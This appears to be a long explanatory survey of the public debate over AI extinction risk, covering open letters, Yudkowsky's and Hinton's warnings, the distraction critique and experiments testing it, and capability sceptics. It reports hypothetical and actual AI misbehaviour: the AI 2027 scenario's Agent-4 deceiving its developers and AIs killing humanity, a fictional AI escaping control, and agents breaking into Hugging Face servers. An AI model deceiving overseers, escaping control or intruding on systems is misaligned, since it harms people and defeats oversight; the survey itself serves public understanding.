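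Swoboda and colleagues discuss a popular reply that they call the "Checkpoints for Intervention" argument. According to this argument, AI will not go in one step from chatbots to systems that can conquer humanity, so people will have many chances to notice trouble and act. Engineers made aircraft safe by learning from crashes. Those who warn of extinction object that people can only learn from failures they survive, and that a superintelligent system would anticipate their attempts to regain control. The argument is stronger if weak systems go wrong in the same ways as strong ones, because early failures would then be useful practice.

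The last premise is that competition discourages caution. The Irish Times' *Why ‘godfather’ of AI Geoffrey Hinton quit Google to speak out* (2023) reports Hinton's view that Google behaved responsibly until Microsoft and OpenAI put their chatbots on the market, after which it "didn't have much choice". Sceptics can use this premise against the warners' own remedy, an international ban, by arguing that if companies cannot stop racing each other, rival governments are unlikely to either. MIRI's *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?* answers that leaders who expect AI to kill them and their children will keep to a treaty and help enforce it against the reckless. This answer applies only to leaders who already accept the rest of the argument, which helps to explain why the warners have put so much effort into persuasion.

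People who accept all five premises can still disagree widely about the danger, because small doubts about each premise compound. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, would put the chance of all five at 33%. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%" unless governments intervene aggressively and soon. Reaching 90% by multiplying five probabilities would require about 98% for each premise, but MIRI instead treats extinction as the default outcome and asks what would prevent it.

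Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a hostile review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, attributes their certainty to a verbal trick that "smuggles their conclusion into the definition of intelligence". The criticism has some merit. If a superintelligence is defined as better than people at everything, including outwitting them, then people lose by definition, but this doesn't show that anyone can build one.

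### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The institute dates the letter 22 March, but it became public about a week later, after someone broke the embargo on social media. According to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023), Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks who founded Mila in Montreal, signed on 29 March.

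The signatories wanted a public pause that outsiders could verify, and a government moratorium if the labs refused. During the pause, the labs and independent experts would agree on safety rules for outside auditors to enforce. Research on other AI could continue. The signatories also asked for new regulators, liability for harm caused by AI, and watermarks to identify synthetic content.

The letter only implies that AI could cause extinction. Its four questions are about propaganda, lost jobs, nonhuman minds that might "obsolete and replace us", and loss of control of civilisation. Its first reference is to the "stochastic parrots" paper, whose writers rejected the letter within days. Staff at the Future of Life Institute had written the letter after consulting Bengio, Russell and others. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), they denied that they were neglecting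 present harms and conceded that they might be wrong about how soon AGI would arrive.

The institute formally addressed the demand to the very few companies able to train such systems. It thought these companies would privately welcome a pause but feared their competitors. More than 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors had signed by the end of March, and the total number of signatures eventually reached 31,810. Pranksters added some fake names early on.

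No lab paused, and Elon Musk, one of the best-known signatories, announced his own AI company that July. In September Max Tegmark told The Guardian (2023) that he had never expected the letter to stop the companies, which he thought were locked in a "race to the bottom". By then the organisers had turned to governments. The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) called for rules instead of a voluntary halt. In Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023), the institute's executive director, Anthony Aguirre, placed his hopes in the AI safety summit Britain was planning for November. If Tegmark's recollection is right, the letter was always meant mainly for the press and politicians, who responded to it much more than the labs did.

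### Yudkowsky in *Time*

Yudkowsky (2023) refused to sign the letter. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, which *Time* published on the day the letter became news, he wrote that a six-month pause would be better than nothing, but that the letter understated the danger and was "asking for too little to solve it". He thought that making superhuman AI safe might take 30 years or more, and that researchers would have to succeed on the first attempt because a failure would kill everyone.

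He wanted a worldwide ban on large training runs, with no end date and no exception for governments or armies. Governments would shut down the big computer clusters, track every advanced chip sold, and cap the computing power used in training, lowering the cap as methods became more efficient. He argued that they should be willing to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", and that nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs.

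Yudkowsky was writing for people outside the AI industry. Friends had told him that when these people first heard about the risk of extinction, they said that perhaps nobody should build AGI. He thought this was saner than anything he had heard from the industry in 20 years, and that people who reacted so sensibly deserved to know how much it would take to stop AGI from being built.

*Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* soon came up at a White House press briefing, where the question drew laughter. The article also divided people who were warning about AI. On the online forum of the effective altruism movement, which had funded much of the early work on AI safety, one reader was alarmed that Yudkowsky, a prominent member of the community, wanted governments to commit in advance to military strikes, even against nuclear powers. Yudkowsky had proposed the strikes to enforce an international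 agreement, including against countries that had never joined it.

### Hinton leaves Google

Metz (2023), in *'The godfather of AI' leaves Google and warns of danger ahead*, reported on 1 May that Geoffrey Hinton had resigned from Google to speak freely. Hinton had signed neither the pause letter nor a milder one from leaders of an academic AI society, because he did not want to criticise Google or other companies while he still worked there. He then corrected the impression that he had left to attack Google. According to DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023), he said he wanted to discuss the dangers "without considering how this impacts Google".

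He had recently changed his mind about the first premise. In AI Business' *A Giant in AI Leaves Google, Fearing a Coming Dystopia*, he recalls thinking machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away, or more. He had also assumed artificial networks were an inferior imitation of the brain. The larger language models of 2022 made him think that what they did might be "actually a lot better than what is going on in the brain".

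Hinton spoke to the general public and set an example for his colleagues. He had no programme comparable to Yudkowsky's, but he urged scientists not to scale AI up further until they knew they could control it. He talked about misinformation, lost jobs and growing inequality as much as extinction, though he told an audience that week that humanity might be "a passing phase in the evolution of intelligence".

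Hinton's resignation had more effect than any new argument could have. Yudkowsky was a self-taught theorist whom many researchers ignored, whereas Hinton had helped to invent the method behind the new systems and had just given up a senior post. It became harder to call the worry a misunderstanding by outsiders, although skill at building neural networks does not make someone an authority on whether they will seize power. When Lovely interviewed him in 2025, Hinton said the biggest change of recent years was that people who are "hard to dismiss" now call AI dangerous.

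### Twenty-two words

Four weeks later, Hinton was the first signatory listed on the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence published by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco. It asked the world to make reducing the "risk of extinction from AI" a priority, as it does with nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers to whole societies.

David Krueger, then an AI researcher at Cambridge, had suggested a single sentence because more people could agree to it than to a letter. The signatories held different views on what the threat would look like and how to stop it. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said in remarks reprinted in Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2023) that listing 30 possible measures "dilutes the message". Many researchers were privately worried but did not know how many others were, and the center wanted a public list of signatories to make that worry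 common knowledge.

In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), Hendrycks points out that countries have cooperated to reduce the risk of nuclear war, and he asks for the same effort on AI. He uses pandemics as an example of a danger the public ignored until it arrived, and he wants institutions in place before AI causes a comparable surprise. Both comparisons also present AI as the kind of problem governments already consider their responsibility, not just as technology news.

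The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the statement, as did academics who wrote the field's standard textbooks, professors from Chinese universities, the climate campaigner Bill McKibben and a former president of Estonia. Nobody from Meta's leadership signed. The list was strong evidence that it wasn't only cranks who worried about extinction, but it didn't show how worried each person was, since someone who put the risk at 2% could sign the same sentence as someone who put it at 90%.

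DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* notes that the one-sentence statement on extinction risk did not describe the danger, propose a remedy or say who should provide one. The companies could therefore sign it and carry on as before. Altman had just threatened to withdraw OpenAI from Europe over the EU's planned AI law, then softened the threat. Critics such as Emily Bender quickly called the statement a distraction.

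Politicians, though, took the statement seriously. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, shared it and said his government was looking at the matter "very carefully". Mowshowitz observed in *AI #14* that no one laughed when a reporter again raised the subject at the White House.

### A scenario with dates

By 2025, the people warning that AI could end humanity included prominent figures, but they still lacked a story that a busy official could picture. "AI 2027", published that April, provided such a story. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left OpenAI because he no longer trusted it to behave responsibly. He wrote the scenario with three other forecasters and the blogger Scott Alexander, who turned their material into a readable narrative.

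The scenario in AI 2027 runs almost month by month. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses AI agents to speed up its own research, and each generation of agents helps build the next. China steals one of the models. In autumn 2027, OpenBrain's staff find signs that their latest system, Agent-4, has been deceiving them, and a committee has to choose between slowing down and staying ahead of China. The reader then picks an ending. If the committee decides to keep racing, the AI systems eventually release biological weapons and kill almost everyone. If it slows down, people regain control of AI, but a small group ends up with enormous power.

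The scenario presents all five premises of the argument as events in a plot. A reader unmoved by instrumental convergence may still follow a story about a committee that has to make a decision with a rival two months behind. The scenario was presented as a forecast, without a list of demands. Readers were asked to take it seriously enough to dispute it, and there were prizes for alternative scenarios.

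"AI 2027" quickly reached its main intended audience. In May 2025, Vice President J. D. Vance told the columnist Ross Douthat that he had read it. Asked whether the United States should pause if AI became dangerous, Vance worried that China would not. A reader can therefore accept much of the scenario and still conclude that the United States should try to win the race, the choice that leads to human extinction in the scenario.

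The dates made the scenario vivid, but they also gave opponents a deadline to judge it by, even though several of its authors thought when it was published that events would probably move more slowly. After Sacks and a White House colleague announced that the talk of imminent AGI had been refuted, Kokotajlo told Lovely that their posts were "deranged and/or dishonest".

### Prohibition, and the argument over frankness

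Yudkowsky addressed the general public again in September 2025 with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, written with Nate Soares, MIRI's president. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) describes the book's central claim as an easy prediction in a field where many are hard. The claim is that people will, by default, lose control if superhuman AI is built, even though nobody can tell when that will be. The book explains the danger, tells a story in which an AI called Sable escapes and destroys humanity, and sets out what governments should do.

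The book repeats the demand Yudkowsky made in *Time*, in more detail. Countries would agree to stop the race to superintelligence and put all large collections of advanced chips under international monitoring, with a suggested threshold as low as eight of the best chips of 2024. In The Decoder's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn*, Yudkowsky says he would call the book a success if it helped bring about an effective treaty, and that anything less would be "a sad little consolation prize on the way to death".

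This was optimistic compared with Yudkowsky's view in 2022. Kraus (2025) recalls in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that on April Fool's Day that year Yudkowsky announced a new strategy for MIRI, "death with dignity", on the grounds that humanity was not going to solve the problem or even try very hard. By 2025 he at least thought a campaign was worth running. The book became a bestseller. According to *One year of PauseAI UK*, the British branch of the protest group PauseAI held a launch party for it in September and screened a documentary in Parliament the following month. The treaty remained a draft on the book's website.

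The book reopened a dispute that the *Time* article had started among people who warn about AI. Alexander's *Book Review* describes two camps. Incrementalists think a cautious tone keeps them on good terms with universities, companies and governments, which prefer to deal with people who sound moderate. MIRI thinks the public is tired of carefully tested messages and might turn against AI if someone put the case plainly. Alexander points out the coincidence that each camp sincerely believes its own message and also thinks it is the more persuasive one.

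The incrementalists can cite the laughter at the White House in March 2023 and the silence two months later. They can also argue that an extreme demand makes people doubt the danger. In the LessWrong discussion of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, one participant who put the risk at about 1% called the proposals "deranged" at that level, but granted that they would make sense at 50%.

For the other side, a modest demand also has drawbacks. If a speaker believes that everyone will die but asks for a six-month pause, listeners will reasonably assume that six months is enough. They may also suspect a hidden motive. Another participant in the same discussion noticed that many people saw the pause letter as a manoeuvre by companies that were losing the race, and thought nobody could read Yudkowsky's article that way. He planned to sign the letter anyway, because supporters can help build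 momentum without agreeing with every word.

The evidence does not settle the dispute. The one-sentence statement did better with officials than the *Time* article, but it had far more eminent backers and asked for much less. A fairer test would be a short, respectable text with a radical demand. The Future of Life Institute published something close to that in October 2025.

The Superintelligence Statement was about as brief as the 2023 statement, but it called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that development would be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". The pause letter had addressed the labs and set a six-month period, whereas the institute now addressed voters and politicians and set conditions for lifting the ban instead of a date. It did not say who would decide when those conditions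 had been met.

The organisers looked for supporters well beyond AI research. Hinton and Bengio signed, along with the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry. The heads of the leading AI companies had signed the warning about extinction two years earlier, but they did not sign this statement, because doing so would have meant opposing their own plans. By August 2026 it had 134,015 signatures, about four times as many as the pause letter. The statement had little immediate political effect. No government had imposed a prohibition by the end of 2025, and that December President Trump signed an order to challenge AI laws that individual American states had passed.

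## The case that extinction talk hides present harms, and the tests of it

Present-harm critics think campaigns against superintelligence do damage even when they fail. While ministers and newspapers discuss whether AI will kill everyone, face-recognition software leads police to arrest the wrong people, and badly paid workers sift violent material out of chatbots' training data. The complaint is older than ChatGPT. Kate Crawford made it in 2016, and experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* feared that stories about superintelligence, though important, might distract people from pressing current issues.

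The complaint is that extinction talk makes AI products seem more powerful than they are, shifts the blame for harm from companies to machines, and takes attention away from people whom AI is already hurting. Any of these claims could be true without the others. Most of the evidence concerns the claim about attention.

### Criti-hype

Lee Vinsel criticized his own field, the academic study of technology, in "You're Doing It Wrong", an essay he posted online in February 2021. He explained how a critic can end up exaggerating a product's power. Suppose a company claims that its software can steer what people buy and how they vote. A critic who repeats the claim as a warning gains readers or a research grant, because a dangerous product attracts more of both than one that half works. The company gains what looks like independent confirmation of its product's power, even though nobody has examined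 what the product actually does to people.

One of Vinsel's examples was *The Social Dilemma*, a 2020 documentary about how social media companies manipulate their users. He thought the film accepted the companies' own claims about how well they could do this. He also borrowed the phrase "wishful worries" from the historian David Brock, meaning "problems that it would be nice to have". *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) reports that both this phrase and "criti-hype" itself are now used against people who warn of extinction. Vinsel returned to the subject in a 2024 essay. According to the summary in NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is*, the essay argues that many academics denounce the harms of technology in public but choose to study the latest hyped invention, which hardly anyone uses yet and which is not harming anyone.

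In Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, a podcast interview with Vinsel, the presenter applied the term "criti-hype" to fears of an AI that fires nuclear weapons or turns everyone into paperclips. The term fits better when a newspaper prints a company's warning about its own model without asking anyone outside the company whether the model can do what the company says. It fits Wiener and Good less well, because no company was selling a thinking machine when they wrote, so their arguments did not come from corporate publicity.

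Emily Bender and Alex Hanna extend the argument in *The AI Con* (2025). They group people who promise a paradise with people who predict extinction, because both believe that an all-powerful machine is coming. They consider "AI" a marketing term for a range of products that have little in common, and they advise readers to ask what task a product automates, who benefits and how it was tested.

Exaggerated claims about AI can themselves cause harm, because a manager who has heard that AI will soon be smarter than people is more likely to trust it with work like answering a helpline. In 2023 an American charity for people with eating disorders announced that it would close its helpline, whose staff had just formed a union. It soon had to withdraw its chatbot as well, because the chatbot was giving users dieting advice.

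However, calling a warning criti-hype does not show that the claim behind it is exaggerated. That requires finding out what the systems can do. If a model can break into other companies' servers, a critic who says so is reporting a fact, even if the company that made the model welcomes the claim.

### Machines that take the blame

Gebru and her "Stochastic Parrots" co-authors answered the pause letter in a statement published on 31 March by her institute, DAIR (2023). They objected mainly to the letter's picture of "powerful digital minds" to which society would have to adapt. Such language, they wrote, leads people to trust what chatbots produce and to hold the machines responsible for it, when "accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders."

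They also saw the race to build larger systems as a series of decisions that companies make for profit and the law can change, rather than a fixed course whose speed is the only thing people can choose. They wanted companies to disclose their training data and model designs, make it clear when media is synthetic, and be accountable for what their products produce. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, including watermarks for synthetic media, which they had proposed themselves in 2021.

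Philip Ball made a similar argument in Prospect in 2026, after the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned with a warning about extinction. Ball thinks the industry has spent years building a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand. He argues that this myth, combined with the belief that technical progress is almost a law of nature, leaves the public with nothing to do except be impressed or frightened.

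The reports that a model "went rogue" at Hugging Face support the claim about blame. But a warning about extinction need not excuse anyone. The pause letter called for liability for harm caused by AI, and Yudkowsky wants governments to shut down the companies' biggest computers. If a company cannot control what it is building, that is, if anything, a reason to hold it responsible. The critics are right about the language many warners and journalists use, but the warners could drop it and keep the rest of their argument.

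### A limited supply of attention

Critics who say extinction talk draws attention away from present harms start with the people missing from the discussion. DAIR's statement lists immigrants who face automated border controls, workers traumatised by filtering chatbots' output, artists whose work companies have taken without payment, and gig workers who struggle to pay their bills, and it argues that they should have a say. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Margaret Mitchell said that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have". Bender went further that July, writing that members of the elite fear extinction because they are "unlikely to experience harm from 'AI' unless everyone else on the planet does first".

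The statement exaggerates when it says that the letter addresses none of the harms already happening, including synthetic media. The letter's first question was about propaganda, but the letter did not address exploited workers or stolen data.

The journal *Nature* backed this complaint in a June 2023 editorial. *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* argues that the image of an all-powerful machine makes governments compete to own it. It says this competition attracts investment, weakens the case for regulation and feeds an arms race in military AI that could end in a catastrophic war. It also objects that extinction talk lets a small, homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation about risk.

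Few critics explain how attention to one danger reduces attention to another. Blake Richards, an AI researcher in Montreal, and three colleagues did so in the magazine *Noema* in July 2023. They argued that people and institutions have limited attention and take cues from one another about where to direct it, so a whole society can end up focusing on the same thing. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* makes a geographic version of the complaint, accusing wealthy people in the global North of "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering".

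Lennard (2026) made almost the same argument in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, published in The Intercept after executives called for a slowdown in September 2026. She writes that, whether or not the executives were sincere, talk of existential risk is "a highly convenient way" to avoid dealing with known harms. She finds the timing suspicious because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines. Whether companies issue warnings to attract investors is a separate question, and Lennard herself mentions that AI shares had fallen during that week's warnings.

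Ball is more interested in whom journalists believe. He thinks they assume that people who build a technology must know best what it will do to the world. When Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that a risk of extinction above 10% within a decade was "not unreasonable", the presenter could only say "Wow. Oh my god." Ball quotes Jack Stilgoe, a science policy researcher at University College London, who writes that if governments regulate for a future fantasy, "we lose sight of where the real power lies".

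In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), a reply to the one-sentence statement on extinction, the philosopher Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan asked why extinction should come first when it is neither the only danger nor the nearest. They pointed to a pandemic, the war in Ukraine, and catastrophic climate change, which had very probably begun. They wrote that the executives who signed the statement should shut their data centres and hand everything over to governments if they truly thought their next systems might kill everyone.

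In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) answers the editors of *Nature* with a rule from risk management: the worse a possible disaster, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. His example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven after managers overruled engineers who had warned about its seals. NASA's managers had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers thought the true figure was about 1 in 100. For a technology that might kill everyone, Price suggests that even the accident rate of commercial flights, roughly one in 10 million, is a crude upper limit on the risk to accept. He argues that anyone who dismisses the danger therefore has to be extraordinarily sure, and he doubts that the editors had the expertise to be that sure.

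Price argues persuasively for taking the danger seriously, but his rule doesn't settle how much time or money it should get. In his account, needless worry does little harm compared with needless complacency. But the critics' whole complaint is that the worry harms people who need help now. Price's answer is to work on both kinds of risk together, as Brauner and Chan (2023) had also urged in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*. That is good advice if attention to extinction doesn't reduce attention to present harms, which is an empirical question.

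### What five headlines did to readers

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the claim on newspaper readers in three online experiments in the first half of 2024, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). The first experiment had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans, for a total of 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice.

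Three groups of participants each read five headlines with short lead texts. One group read about AI as a catastrophic risk, another about harms it already does, and the third about its benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the groups' reading would differ in content but not in tone.

Participants then rated statements about existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first experiment, they rated how likely AI was to cause each outcome, or to be capable of causing it. The researchers came to think this "capability" question mixed up two ideas, so in the second experiment they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. The third experiment used all three questions.

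The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed the ratings, in points on the scale. The adjusted P-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least that large if the headlines made no difference, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested. Researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as evidence of a real effect.

| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
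| Capability, existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| Capability, existential risks | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Capability, existential risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability, immediate risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability, immediate risks | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability, immediate risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood, immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
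| Likelihood, immediate risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact, immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact, immediate risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The extinction headlines made readers somewhat more worried about existential risks. If they had also distracted readers from present harms, the seven estimates for immediate risks should be negative. Six are positive, though only one is statistically reliable. The seventh is a fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment, about 5% of the scale's range, which narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Perhaps a biased hiring program seems less important to people who have just read about human extinction. The larger third experiment did not reproduce the fall, but it had no British participants, and it asked people to rate every statement in each category instead of just one.

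In the third experiment, readers in every group rated present harms as more likely than existential ones, and AI as more capable of causing present harms. They rated the impact of both about equally. A year of prominent warnings had not persuaded these readers that extinction was the likelier danger, which counts against the strongest versions of the distraction claim. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages and found that talk of nearer harms also worked better for campaigners.

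The article's title overstates its results. Hoes and Gilardi write that they "do not find consistent evidence" of distraction, and Hoes said in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. Mowshowitz, who warns of extinction, was less careful. In *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, he wrote that Hoes had checked the common claim about distraction and that it "simply is not true". He called her phrase "sci-fi doom" obnoxious, but said it showed that any bias she had ran against her finding.

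The experiment can't support his conclusion, because it measured how five headlines affected people a few minutes later, while the critics object to the effect of years of coverage. The control group had also lived through those years, so comparing the two groups can't show the effect of that coverage.

A rating scale also lets people rate every risk highly, so someone can give both bias and extinction nine out of ten. The critics' argument is mostly about people who have to choose, such as an editor with one front page, a legislator with time for one hearing or a foundation with a fixed budget. Hoes and Gilardi did ask participants in the first two experiments to rank risks and to sign a petition for responsible AI, which comes closer to a choice, but their main results concern the ratings. They didn't study editors, legislators or funders.

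### Laws, grants and searches

Nicolas Kayser-Bril of AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin group that investigates automated decisions, thinks that talk of extinction distracted politicians. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (2026), he points out that official papers once used "AI risks" to mean proven risks. He cites an American document from 2016 and a European Commission document from 2021, neither of which lists the collapse of society as a risk. In September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the one-sentence statement on extinction in a speech, then seconds later praised the voluntary rules that American companies had drawn up. Kayser-Bril adds that a few months later she pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act.

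Kayser-Bril is right that officials adopted the language of extinction in 2023. A 2016 US government report, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, had considered the fear of uncontrollable machines and concluded that it should have little influence on policy. But two documents and a speech are a small sample, and he does not count how often officials mentioned present harms before and after the shift. The AI Act that the EU adopted in 2024 kept its rules on face recognition and on software that screens job applicants, and added rules for the most powerful general-purpose models. Von der Leyen could have wanted to weaken it for other reasons, such as pressure from industry and from governments that feared falling behind.

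Other official records from the period give mixed evidence. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as catastrophic risks. At the British AI safety summit a few days later, three of the four round tables on risk were about dangers cited in warnings of extinction, and the fourth was about democracy, civil rights and fairness together. In February 2024 a House of Lords committee called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems.

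Swoboda and colleagues break the distraction argument into four effects that its supporters attribute to extinction talk: it increases hype and investment, gives technology executives more influence, leads companies to steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for the future. For each effect, they ask whether it happened, whether extinction talk caused it, and whether it would draw attention away from present harms.

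Funding for generative AI did rise almost eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion. But Swoboda and colleagues think ChatGPT is the simpler explanation, since it could have caused both the investment and the fear. AI executives are influential, but so were tobacco and energy executives, who played risks down. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills against deepfakes and other fake content and vetoed the one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. He might have done the reverse if extinction talk had crowded out present harms in California.

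Risto Uuk and the six colleagues who wrote the paper with him are less convincing about the companies. They cite the apology Google's chief executive made for the historically absurd pictures its image generator produced as evidence that companies do talk about present harms. But a company that apologises after a scandal may still prefer to discuss the distant future the rest of the time. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute.

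Swoboda and colleagues base their claim that attention to present harms did not fall on an analysis from late 2023. Its author worked in AI governance and admitted to being closer to the extinction warners than to their critics. The analysis compared the months before and after that spring's warnings. Google searches for algorithmic bias and for most of the leading critics' organisations held steady or rose, and the critics gained Twitter followers at least as fast as before. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League a five-year grant of $570,000 in 2021 and a three-year grant of $1.33 million in August 2023. That November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present effects.

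The author also tried to separate the effect of extinction talk on searches from the effect of general interest in AI. Most of the results were too close to zero to distinguish from chance. More searches about extinction were weakly associated with more searches for the Algorithmic Justice League and fewer about copyright.

This evidence makes a collapse of interest in present harms very unlikely. But ChatGPT raised interest in almost everything to do with AI, which could mask a smaller loss in the same figures. If grants to the critics doubled but would have tripled without the extinction warnings, the warnings still cost them money. Foundations also plan grants many months ahead, so the awards of August 2023 may reflect decisions made before the pause letter.

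### How far apart the camps are

Distraction would matter less if the two camps wanted the same things. Bristow and colleagues argue that the division between these groups, which they call "Ethics" and "Alignment", is largely a caricature. Both groups distrust the technology companies, worry about competition and weak accountability, and support many of the same proposals for regulation. The usual labels of "short-term" and "long-term" problems are also misleading, because discrimination will be around for the foreseeable future, while loss of control could do serious harm within a decade. A rule requiring companies to let outsiders test their models before release would help to find both racial bias and hacking ability.

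But some of the differences Swoboda and colleagues describe are real disagreements. People in the Alignment camp think uncontrollable AI will eventually be possible, while those in the Ethics camp consider the chance negligible in the foreseeable future. Alignment researchers mostly want to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations, whereas Ethics researchers prioritize those who already bear the heaviest burdens. The remedies can also compete for resources. Swoboda and colleagues concede that removing biased text from training data might not reduce the risk of extinction, so a regulator with few inspectors would still have to choose what to inspect.

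Bristow and colleagues also agree with the critics that extinction talk benefits companies whether or not the danger is real, and that well-meaning academics who engage in it can promote those companies' interests unintentionally. Some critics would like the Alignment camp to admit this before they cooperate. Others reject the idea of cooperating at all. By 2024 the dispute was so bitter that Bristow and colleagues withheld some references to protect the people involved.

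### Evidence that would settle it

Bristow and colleagues recommend testing the contentious claims, and the claim about attention is easier to test than most. Legislative staff, editors and grant officers help decide which issues get attention. Researchers could give each of them a briefing on extinction, present harms or something unrelated to AI, then ask them to fill five places on a hearing schedule or divide a fixed budget. If those who read about extinction gave less to bias and fraud than those who read the unrelated briefing, the critics would have direct evidence for their claim. If the extra places or money for extinction came from topics unrelated to AI, Price's advice to do both would look much better.

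Records of what institutions did would show whether the effect occurs outside an experiment. But warnings usually coincide with the release of new AI systems, which attract attention of every kind, so the effect of the warnings is hard to isolate. Coxon's resignation in September 2026 is a better test than most because one employee chose the date. Researchers could count articles, bills and hearings about data centres, deepfakes and automated hiring before and after it, and compare newspapers and state legislatures that took up his warning with those that hardly noticed. If Lennard's suspicion is right, opposition to data centres should have weakened where the warnings were most prominent.

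Whether grants for work on extinction reduce the funding for work on present harms depends mainly on where the money would otherwise have gone. A donor who would have paid for malaria nets has not taken money from the Algorithmic Justice League, but a foundation with a single budget for AI may well have. Rejected applications and minutes of meetings would be better evidence of this than lists of successful grants.

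Even complete records would show only whether attention moved from present harms to extinction risk, not whether it should have. Someone who thinks extinction has a 10% chance of happening within a decade would want some attention to move, while someone who thinks it has no chance would object to losing even one hearing on present harms.

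## The case that AI is weaker or more ordinary than claimed

Capability sceptics think people who warn of extinction greatly overestimate what AI will do in the next few years. They make two arguments, which people often conflate. The first is about the technology. Yann LeCun says language models lack abilities that human-level intelligence requires, and Gary Marcus says they remain too unreliable. The second is about society. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to become very capable, but they think people will take decades to put it to use and can stay in control of it throughout. A laboratory breakthrough could quickly refute LeCun and Marcus, but Narayanan and Kapoor would say it changed very little.

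### LeCun on what language models lack

A language model learns by repeatedly predicting the next word in a text. LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until the end of 2025, thinks a system that learns this way will never match a person, or even a cat. In a 2024 interview with Lex Fridman, he listed four things such models could do only in a primitive way or not at all: understand the physical world, form lasting memories, reason and plan.

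LeCun traces the first gap to the training data. By his estimate, a large model of the time was trained on about 20 trillion bytes of text, which would take a person 170,000 years to read. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerve carries 20 megabytes a second, the child has taken in about 1,000 trillion bytes, or 50 times as much. Children born blind also grow up intelligent, so the number of bytes can't fully explain the gap. But they handle objects and move around, and he argues that text leaves out most of what people learn that way.

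He has also argued that long answers are bound to go wrong. If each word has a small chance, e, of introducing an error that later words can't correct, an answer of n words stays correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. When e is one in a thousand, a 1,000-word answer has a 37% chance of staying correct, and a 5,000-word answer has less than 1%.

The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that a model can't notice a mistake and go back. Newer models often can, because companies train them to work through a problem before answering. The Hugging Face break-in was the work of hundreds of agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with software tools. They could hardly have managed it if their errors had compounded as LeCun described, or if they had been unable to plan. The break-in does little to test his claim about the physical world. LeCun is still pursuing a different approach, and left Meta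 to found a company that builds "world models", which learn from video and other sensory data to predict what will happen next.

LeCun also argues, independently of these claims, that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate. In *Scientific American* in 2019, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador wrote that people seek power because they evolved as social animals competing for status and survival, while machines have no such history.

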